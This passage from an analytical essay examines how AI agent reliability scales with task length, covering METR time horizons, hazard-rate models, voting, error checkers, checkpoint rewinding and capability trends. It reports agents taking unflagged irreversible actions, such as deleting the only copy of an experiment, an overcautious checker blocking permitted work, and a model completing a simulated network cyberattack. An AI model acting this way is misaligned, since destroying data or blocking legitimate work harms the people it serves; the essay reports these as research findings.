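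Occasional failures on trivial tasks have the same effect. The logistic curve treats success on very short tasks as practically certain, so a few failures there flatten it. To see how much this mattered, METR altered Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

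The human times are noisy too. METR reckons that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates it uses for untimed tasks are within a factor of four. METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 17%. With other reasonable curves, and with or without the tasks that METR has published, the ratio is between 17% and 23%.

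METR stresses that this correction is uncertain. If it is roughly right, about half of the apparent gap was an artefact, but the 80% horizon would still be around a fifth of the 50% horizon, and that difference needs explaining.

The failures on trivial tasks may also be real. One of METR's alternative curves assumes that a model fails at least 0.5% of the time, however short the task, an idea taken from research on human slips. Such a model could keep getting better at long tasks but never be dependable enough for a short task that requires a 99.9% success rate.

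### Whether the hazard declines

The simplest way to repair the half-life model is to let the hazard change. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which medical researchers and engineers use for survival times:

success on a task of length t = exp(−(λ × t)ᵏ).

The number λ sets how quickly success falls overall, and k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

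Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with the strongest models of the time mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put k at about 0.6 for most agents. With that value, the 80% horizon should be 15% of the 50% horizon, which is close to METR's corrected figures for Opus 4.6.

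Newer models had a much lower λ than older ones but about the same k. Hamilton's k for people was lower, about 0.37, which would mean that people who survive the start of a task seldom fail later. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant hazard predicts 6%. Hamilton and Ord both suggest that people may be better at correcting their mistakes than models are. Ord also suggests that the shape of the human curve could come from averaging over people of different skill. The less skilled ones drop out early, which would produce the same shape even if each person had a constant hazard. METR adds that its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

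The Weibull curve doesn't fit better than METR's logistic curve. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fit better for seven models and the logistic for seven others, and a joint analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Estimates for single models can also be odd. Ord had been sure that Opus 4.5, with its long 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon, would have a k more like a person's. Instead, its estimated k was ordinary and its λ was human-like, and he said he was puzzled.

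A bigger problem is that METR's results show that an agent completed a smaller share of eight-hour tasks than of one-hour tasks, but not when a run went wrong. The claim that the hazard declines as a task goes on is inferred by comparing different tasks, and it holds only if the long tasks are like the short ones with more work added.

### Tasks that are nearly always or never completed

The half-life model probably doesn't apply equally to all tasks of similar length. METR tested an agent built on GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. METR runs each task six times. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the half-life model applied equally to all of them, all six runs would have the same result on only about one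 task in twenty.

The time a task takes a person is therefore only a rough measure of how hard it is for an agent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates how rough the measure is, using a method from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. For a task two standard deviations harder, the factor is more than 20.

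Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. If each task has its own constant hazard, the agent fails the hard ones quickly and completes the easy ones even when they are long, so the average success rate over all tasks falls more slowly than an exponential. If the hazards are spread out by the factor of 4.7 above, the 80% horizon of the whole suite is about 18% of the 50% horizon. This is again close to METR's corrected figures, even though the hazard stays constant during each run. The calculation is rough because the factor of 4.7 came from a different kind of curve, but it shows that a mix of easy and hard tasks could account for the whole misfit. GPT-5's results are direct evidence that the mix exists.

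Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also found that scores fell with task length much more in some kinds of work than in others. They ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, which would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score, which gave credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A person may need hours to read and reconcile five technical specifications, while an agent can load them all in a few steps. In such cases the number of steps, n, stays small however long the task takes a human.

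The mix also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. It could mean the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, or on a task picked at random. The second is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate. The reanalysis finds that the two differ by about a factor of ten and argues that the shorter one matters in practice, since people can't choose only tasks of average difficulty. A METR researcher replied that METR's own method is closer to the random-task version. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones, so the right value is still very uncertain.

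### What happens within a run

Learning whether agents become more or less likely to err as a task goes on requires checking their individual steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* has the cleanest experiment. The researchers chose a task that was long but not hard, so that a failure couldn't be due to missing knowledge or a bad plan. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, so an earlier mistake didn't count against it again.

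All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. An agent with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models went much longer without an error than smaller ones, even when both started out nearly perfect.

Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, and the researchers tested two possible reasons. The growing text might have become harder to handle, or the models might have been reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate these, the researchers rewrote the record of previous turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the record, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. With more errors, accuracy dropped further. Seeing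 their own mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that language models are trained to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a record full of wrong sums makes further wrong sums more likely.

Making models larger fixed the loss of accuracy caused by length, but not the loss caused by earlier errors. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier answers contained no errors, but they still got worse when it did. Versions of Qwen3 that reason through a problem before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped, while telling the model to check its answers helped only partly.

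The researchers then asked how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the final sum right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the constant-error formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions (99.99% accuracy) and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900 (99.95%). An ordinary test would not reveal this difference, but it let GPT-5 do a job five times as long.

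Adding numbers is an unusual task because every step is alike and a model can group the additions instead of doing them in order. The researchers say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, such as shopping on a simulated website. But agents that reason before each action are now standard, so the effect may be weaker in current systems than in the plain models that showed it most clearly.

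Mittal (2026) also reports in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that agents deteriorate within a run. She tested nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances, and collected 10,664 runs. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant success rate per step best described how task success fell as tasks got longer. In most of the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then collapsed. On a task that required following a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen.

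In the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal takes this to mean that agents became more likely to make new errors as the runs went on, but the share would fall even if that likelihood stayed constant. Her agents rarely recovered from an error, so a wrong balance early on would make later balances wrong too. She also projects 42% success over eight steps from an average per-step success rate of 61%, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, so her raw results deserve more weight than her projections.

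Shortening the record made Mittal's agents worse, but deleting old turns helped in the running-sum experiment. Trimming probably helps when the deleted text is almost all old mistakes and hurts when the agent still needs some of it.

Khanal and colleagues looked for collapse, when an agent stops making coherent progress and starts repeating itself or inventing results. They flagged a run if its choice of tools suddenly became disorderly. The more capable models had the highest rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to these models attempting more ambitious plans. They also note that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so errors come in clusters.

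For the same average number of errors, more runs are error-free when errors cluster than when they occur independently, just as clustered defects leave more computer chips intact. An agent whose mistakes lead to further mistakes will therefore complete more tasks than expected from its average error rate, and preventing the first mistake matters more than preventing later ones.

Agents can get worse during a run even though METR's data seem to show a declining hazard. The experiments follow single runs of uniform tasks, while METR's curve averages over tasks that vary enormously in difficulty. With such a wide mix, the average could show a declining hazard even if the hazard within each task is constant or rises moderately.

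### What the shape means for small gains

The effect of a small improvement depends on k. The table compares three cases, and in each, "halving the hazard" means halving the chance of failure at every point of the task. The value of 1.5 is only an example of a rising hazard, and the figures in months are based on horizons continuing to double every four or seven months.

| k | Halving the hazard multiplies the horizon by | Horizon doublings from 10% to 90% success | Time, at 4 or 7 months per doubling |
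|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (declining) | 3.2 | 7.4 | 30 or 52 months |
| 1 (constant) | 2 | 4.5 | 18 or 31 months |
| 1.5 (rising) | 1.6 | 3.0 | 12 or 21 months |

In the first row, where the hazard declines during a task, a cut in errors adds more length, but a given task takes longer to become reliable. An agent that survives the early part of a task can go a long way, so a modest cut in errors adds a lot of length. The doublings observed so far would therefore have needed only modest cuts, each reducing the hazard by about a third instead of a half. At that rate, an extra nine of reliability would take 22 or 39 months. If the hazard rises within each run, a particular job goes from failing to working more abruptly than Ord's model implies.

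If the declining hazard comes from a mix of tasks, the first row describes the average over a whole benchmark, while any single task may follow the second or third. A firm that wants an agent for one particular job could see its success rate go from 10% to 90% in about a year, while the benchmark average rises much more slowly. The firm would have trouble predicting when, because a job that is one standard deviation harder than its length suggests becomes feasible 2.2 doublings late, which is about 9 months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower. If the agent fails every time because it can't do one necessary subtask, making fewer errors on the other steps won't help.

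How the hazard changes over a task matters most for work that needs very high success rates. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do tasks of about ten minutes at 99% success if the hazard were constant, but only tasks of less than 40 seconds if the hazard declined with a Weibull shape parameter (k) of 0.6. Ord found a 20-fold difference in the 99% horizon even between the Weibull and logistic curves, which fit METR's data about equally well. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths to measure the 99% horizon properly, which is more in a single range than its whole suite now contains.

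## How checking and repetition can turn a small gain into a large one

A developer can often make an agent more reliable without improving the model, either by running each step several times and taking a vote on the answers, or by adding a check that catches mistakes before they spoil the task. With either method, a modest improvement in the model can improve the agent far more than it would alone. Voting also has a threshold, because if individual runs are wrong more often than right, the vote will be wrong even more often.

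### Voting among several attempts

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a firm has already paid each of its invoices, and gets 10% of these yes-or-no decisions wrong. The firm could run three copies and go with the majority, which is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. If each copy errs with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of that is

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³,

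or 2.8%. Five copies bring it down to 0.86%. But if each copy is wrong 60% of the time, three copies are wrong 65% of the time and five are wrong 68% of the time. For a yes-or-no question the dividing line is 50%.

The table shows the effect on a job that needs 100 such decisions to be right.

| Error of one copy | Error with three votes | Error with five votes | 100 right, one copy | 100 right, three votes | 100 right, five votes |
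|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.003% | 6% | 42% |
| 5% | 0.73% | 0.12% | 0.6% | 48% | 89% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |

Halving the error rate of a single copy from 10% to 5% leaves the unaided agent useless for this job, but raises the five-vote version's success rate from 42% to 89%. When a single copy's error rate, e, is small, the error rate is about 3e² with three votes and 10e³ with five, so halving e cuts them to a quarter and an eighth. An improvement that would double the length of task a lone agent can manage therefore multiplies that length by about four with three votes and eight with five. Voting uses three or five times as much computing.

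### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics*, asked whether engineers could build a dependable computer from parts that each fail at random. Running the calculation several times and taking a vote isn't enough, because the device that counts the votes is also made of unreliable parts. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

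Von Neumann's basic circuit feeds the outputs of three identical networks into a part that passes on the majority answer. If each network is wrong with probability η and the voting part itself fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Say the networks are wrong 10% of the time and the voting part fails 1% of the time. One vote brings the error down to 3.7%. A second vote, among three such results, brings it down to 1.4%, and with more rounds it settles at about 1.03%. The error can't fall below 1%, because the final voting part still fails 1% of the time.

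If the voting part fails one time in six or more, each round of voting makes the result less reliable. Lowering its failure rate from 17% to 16% therefore makes repair possible. But a machine just below that threshold would still be unreliable, because repeated voting can only hold the error at 38% when the voting part fails 16% of the time, compared with 15% when it fails 10% of the time.

Reliable computing is harder than restoring a single signal because the parts must also do the calculation. Von Neumann showed that it is possible with majority-vote parts that fail independently at most 0.73% of the time, according to *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018). The limit varies with the parts and design, and Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, put the exact limit at about 8.9% for circuits in which every part has two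 inputs and sends its output to only one other part.

*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes the general result that, when noise is below the threshold, a noisy circuit can imitate a perfect one with "a modest overhead" in parts. In practice, the overhead can still be very large. Shannon reports von Neumann's estimate that if parts fail once in 200 operations, reducing the failure rate to one in 10²⁰ takes about 60,000 times as many parts. A machine as complex and fast as the brain, built that way, would make about one error in a hundred years.

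Agents have an advantage over von Neumann's circuits because an ordinary computer program can count their votes and will almost never miscount. When another AI model has to judge which answer is right, the watchman problem returns, because the judge can also make mistakes.

### What a checker adds

Votes only work if a program can tell whether two answers agree. Three copies of an agent will never write the same paragraph of a market report, but a checker might still notice that a paragraph cites the wrong year. If the checker catches a share v of all errors and the agent repairs them, the error rate that remains is e × (1 − v). The length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate then grows by a factor of

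1 / (1 − v).

A checker that catches half of an agent's errors doubles the length of task the agent can complete. One that catches 90% makes it ten times as long, and one that catches 99% makes it a hundred times as long. With the 90% checker, an agent that errs on one step in a hundred gets as far as an unchecked agent that errs on one in a thousand. Improving the checker from 90% to 95% doubles the length again, as would halving the model's own error rate.

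The tenfold gain is the best case. If the agent repairs only 80% of the errors that the 90% checker catches, it can complete tasks 3.6 times as long, not ten times. The checker may also flag correct steps. If one step in a hundred is wrong and the checker flags 5% of the correct ones, it raises more than five false alarms for every error it catches. A false alarm only wastes time if the agent redoes the step equally well, but it adds an error if the agent replaces a correct step with a wrong one.

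### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

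The researchers split the job so that each call to the model made a single move. The model received the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was not of that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call. No call included the full history of the puzzle, so there was no long record to confuse the model.

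For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. If the rule requires a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The system also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than about 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Early tests had shown that such answers often came from a model that had become confused. The error rate was around 10% for answers above roughly 700 tokens, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

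The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. If it made one error in a thousand moves, it would have almost no chance of finishing the puzzle alone. With voting, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. That took more than three million calls, and nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move, because very few moves needed more.

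The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost for s moves is proportional to s × ln(s). For a billion moves at the same error rate, the formula gives a lead of four instead of three. However, the task must be split into small pieces. If the model got 99% of moves right and each call had to make 1,000 of them, the formula would multiply the cost by about 23,000, because two copies would rarely agree on the whole sequence.

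The table uses the same formulas to show how much the number of votes needed for a 95% chance of completing the million moves depends on the quality of the model. The figures are for the case where errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative.

| Error on a single move | Lead required | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | no lead is enough | |
| 49% | 421 | about 21,000 |
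| 40% | 42 | about 210 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |

There is a true threshold at 50% accuracy, but a model that has just crossed it is still far too expensive to use. The cost falls sharply over the next few percentage points, and the system becomes affordable. Further improvements matter much less. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 0.1% cuts the number of votes needed by only about two thirds. This is one reason a small, cheap model was the best choice for the experiment.

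The puzzle is a nearly ideal case for this method. The researchers knew the steps in advance, and every step was equally simple. Each had exactly one right answer, so a program could compare votes character by character. A few lines of text gave the model all the information it needed for the next call. Because the researchers also knew the correct moves, they could estimate the model's error rate beforehand and work out how many votes to pay for. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, but they wanted to learn whether models can carry out a long plan without mistakes.

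Carrying out a plan is only part of most jobs, because someone also has to decide what the steps are. A client who wants a market report can't supply a list of the million small steps needed to produce it. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had agents split a multiplication problem into smaller ones themselves and vote on how to do it. With enough votes, the system always got the product of two five-digit numbers right, and it reached 95% accuracy for six-digit numbers. But multiplication has one right answer, and the researchers leave open which important problems are hard to split up this way.

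### Errors that all copies share

Voting corrects errors only if the copies make different ones. Suppose again that each copy gets 10% of decisions wrong, but now on 2% of decisions every copy makes the same mistake, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous. On the other 98%, each copy errs independently about 8.2% of the time, which keeps its total at 10%. Three votes then reduce the error rate to 3.9% and five reduce it to 2.5%, but no number of votes can bring it below 2%. A single copy has an even chance of making about 7 decisions in a row without an error. Unlimited voting raises that to only 34, whereas without shared errors it would keep rising as votes were added, with no upper limit.

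A new version of the model raises the limit on what voting can achieve only if it reduces the errors that the copies share. Halving only those errors, from 2% to 1%, would double the achievable length, even though each copy would score only slightly better on an ordinary test. Halving each copy's total error rate would not raise the limit if the shared 2% remained.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. At about one error per thousand moves, each test run would have contained only around ten errors. The test could therefore show that most errors weren't repeated, but it could easily have missed a small fraction that were, and some repeated errors did appear in the full run. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of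 the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number.

One move needed 18 votes. The model received the disks on each peg as a list with the top disk last. In both wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, it read one peg's list from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13, but the two answers differed on where disk 13 ended up. Votes had to match on both the move and the new position, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates, which probably helped the right answer win. The researchers could find no reason why this position was so much harder than a million similar ones.

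One suggestion is to rephrase the question for each copy, or to use different models, so that errors are more independent. That may work for accidental misreadings. It seems less promising when all the models lack the same knowledge, or when the client's instructions are wrong.

### When the agent misses its first mistake

Checkers are harder to build for real tasks, where nobody has a list of correct moves. Rahman, Kim and colleagues collected 2,518 runs by agents built on various leading models (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 2026). The agents were repairing software, working at a command line or analysing biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

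After their first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never noticed the mistake, according to AI models that read the agents' reasoning. When they did notice, an error message had usually alerted them. Without one, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven. The last step looked correct in 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, so someone who checked only that step would have missed most of those failures.

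Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery figures as directional, and the average combines two very different results. Agents repairing software overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the error later. Agents working at the command line usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Nearly three quarters of the runs were command-line tasks, so the overall recovery rate mostly reflects those. Good feedback seems to matter more than whether the agent can spot its own errors.

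The researchers then asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best of them picked the exact step in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the command-line runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in about half of the runs of each kind. Judging whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but false alarms removed much of the benefit. Of 600 software runs, 306 were faulty. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of these but also flagged more than half of the good runs. If a client had accepted only the runs GPT-5.5 passed, about 71% of them would have been correct, compared with 49% without the check.

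Rahman and colleagues also used the human labels to train Scout, a much smaller model, to find mistakes. Given several attempts at the same task, Scout picks the one it rates most likely to be correct.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Best attempt according to Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

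On Terminal-Bench, failures fell by nearly half with no change to the agent. This is the best evidence here that a checker can produce a large gain on realistic work, though the benchmark has only 89 tasks and most of Scout's training runs were also command-line tasks. On biology, which Scout was not trained on, the gain was three percentage points. When Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, did the same job on Terminal-Bench, the attempts it picked succeeded 80.9% of the time, no better than attempts picked at random.

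Picking the best attempt also requires that at least one attempt succeeds. GPT-5 failed all six attempts on about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, so even a perfect checker choosing among those attempts would have found a success on only about two thirds of the tasks.

### Actions that can't be undone

Voting and selection work only while the agents' attempts have no lasting effect. A firm can choose the best of five agents' email drafts before sending one, but not after sending all five. The harness therefore has to run the attempts in separate copies of the environment or finish the vote before any agent acts.

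Agents don't reliably recognise the actions that need this care. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent hadn't acknowledged any risk. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then completed its task, so the benchmark counted the run as a success.

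One remedy is to make more actions reversible. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a harness feature that saves the agent's conversation and working files each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose one of these checkpoints and write a note to itself about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and conversation from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

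The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. The agent could submit its work repeatedly, and after each failed attempt it learned the first requirement it hadn't met. A run ended after the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. The researchers compared rewinding with three alternatives.

| What happens after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
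|---|---|---|
| The agent carries on from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| It carries on, and another model blocks actions it judges unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| It starts over with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| It can rewind to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In the second row, an overcautious checker nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate by blocking actions. The system blocked an action even when the reviewer crashed or gave an unreadable reply. But not every block was a mistake. In the paper's example, the agent was about to rewrite a reference file that the task required it to leave alone.

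In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and list a set of image files without changing any of them. Six of the files had been deliberately damaged. The researchers describe three versions of the agent, all of which ran into trouble while making the list. The version that carried on had used a wrong setting that overwrote the damaged files with valid ones, and it couldn't recreate the originals exactly. The version that started over got the files back but lost its finished repairs each time, and it hadn't succeeded after 26 attempts. The version with AgentRewind chose the same wrong setting, but it went back to just before that choice, kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

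Restoring the files mattered most. When the system rewound the conversation but not the files, the agent's memory no longer matched the files it was working on. GPT-5.4's success rate then fell to 43.9%, well below its rate when it carried on without rewinding.

The tasks suited rewinding because they were full of operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On the standard Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of about four tasks. The agent also had an accurate checker that flagged any unmet requirement, and most clients can't provide one. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's own workspace, so it can't take back an email, a payment or a change to somebody else's database.

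### Whether the gain comes from the harness or the model

The fairest way to divide credit between the model and the harness is to change one at a time. In the Hanoi experiment, the model stayed the same and the harness took it from almost no chance of success to a perfect run, so nearly all the gain came from the harness and the people who supplied the strategy. The model still had to be good enough at single moves, because no number of votes would have helped if it had gotten most of them wrong in the same way.

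AgentRewind allows a more even comparison because it tested two models with and without rewinding. Switching from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.4 without rewinding added 28.5 percentage points, and adding rewinding to the smaller model added 17.5. Those gains sum to 46 points, but making both changes added 54. The stronger model made better use of rewinding, so the extra 8 points can't sensibly be attributed to the model or the harness alone.

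A better harness tends to produce the larger gain when the model can already do each step some of the time, a test or vote can identify its good attempts, and failed attempts do no lasting damage. A better model is necessary when every attempt fails or all copies make the same mistake. Users may not be able to tell which of the two caused an improvement. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 with rewinding to replace GPT-5.4 mini without it, the success rate on these tasks would have risen from 34% to 88% in one release, and most users would probably have credited the new model with the entire gain.

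## Whether measured capability rises smoothly or in jumps

A single release can't show whether AI progress is jumping, speeding up or continuing as before, so records that cover many models over several years are better evidence. In the two best-known records, from Epoch AI and METR, measured capability rises fairly steadily, and it began rising faster in 2024.

### Two long records

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. No single benchmark could cover the whole period, because good models soon get nearly full marks on easy tests and weak models get almost none on hard ones. Epoch AI estimates test difficulty and model capability together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. METR tracks capability with a different measure, the 50% time horizon.

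| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 40 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about a work week |

The ECI scores come from two Epoch AI pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. The horizons up to Opus 4.6 are rounded figures from the newsletter Understanding AI. (METR's older, smaller set of tasks had put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes.)

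Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year instead of 8. Between GPT-5 and Astra it rose at about 16 points a year, so the public record shows one acceleration in 2024 and little change in pace since. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and checking which curve best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's first, o1, which work through a problem before answering.

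METR's time horizons have a similar bend, but people disagree about how fast they have grown since. In the long-run trend, the horizon doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 89 days, which would be seventeenfold a year. Because growth compounds, these differences soon become large. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach about three work weeks after two years of doubling every seven months, and about 35 work weeks if it doubled every 3.5 months.

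The newest figures are from November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months and that Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled 1.7 times in the seven months since Opus 4.6, or once every four months. That is no faster than before, though the comparison is rough because METR measured the two models on different suites.

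The record is also patchy for the middle of 2026. Until the new suite arrived, METR couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 might have looked much alike, and a real jump could have gone unnoticed. Before that, the gaps between models were sometimes uneven. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. At one doubling every four months, Opus 4.6 came two months earlier than expected, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in any single estimate.

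### Two tests with sudden rises

Single tests can look very different from these long records. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of small video games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but at launch the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 July, ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30%. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

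Some of that steepness comes from the scoring. ARC Prize divides the number of moves a person needs by the number an agent makes, and squares the result. An agent that finishes every level but takes ten times as many moves as a person would score 1%. At twice as many moves it would score 25%, and at 1.26 times as many, about 63%. A big improvement, from fifty times as many moves as a person to ten times as many, would therefore barely change the score.

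Percentages also compress differences near 0% and 100%. One way to correct for this is to use the odds, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100%. The odds rose about 86-fold in the four months between the March and July scores, then almost fourfold in the six weeks from July to September. Both rates are roughly a tripling every month, so there is no sign of an extra jump at Astra. But three scores can't show whether the climb between March and July was steady, and this test had no earlier trend to compare a new model against. The scores do show extremely fast progress on a kind of puzzle that models could hardly do at the start of the year.

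The second case is a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses to test whether models can carry out a cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, from the first look around to full control of the network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the institute reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

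In the same set of runs, the share of attacks completed rose from zero to 30% in one generation of models, while the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22. The step count is better for forecasting, because someone who saw the average reach 16 could have guessed that complete attacks weren't far off. The share of completed attacks is closer to what a network's owner fears, although an intruder who gets halfway can also do a lot of harm.

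A few of the 32 steps are probably much harder than the others. If all the steps were equally hard and an attack ended at the first step the agent couldn't do, an agent that averages 16 steps would succeed at each one about 95.3% of the time and finish about one attack in five. An agent that averages 22 would succeed at each one 97.6% of the time and finish nearly half. Both actual completion rates were lower, though ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck. If a few steps are much harder, weaker agents would keep stopping at the same places, and an agent that got past one of them would complete several more steps at once.

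### The dispute over emergent abilities

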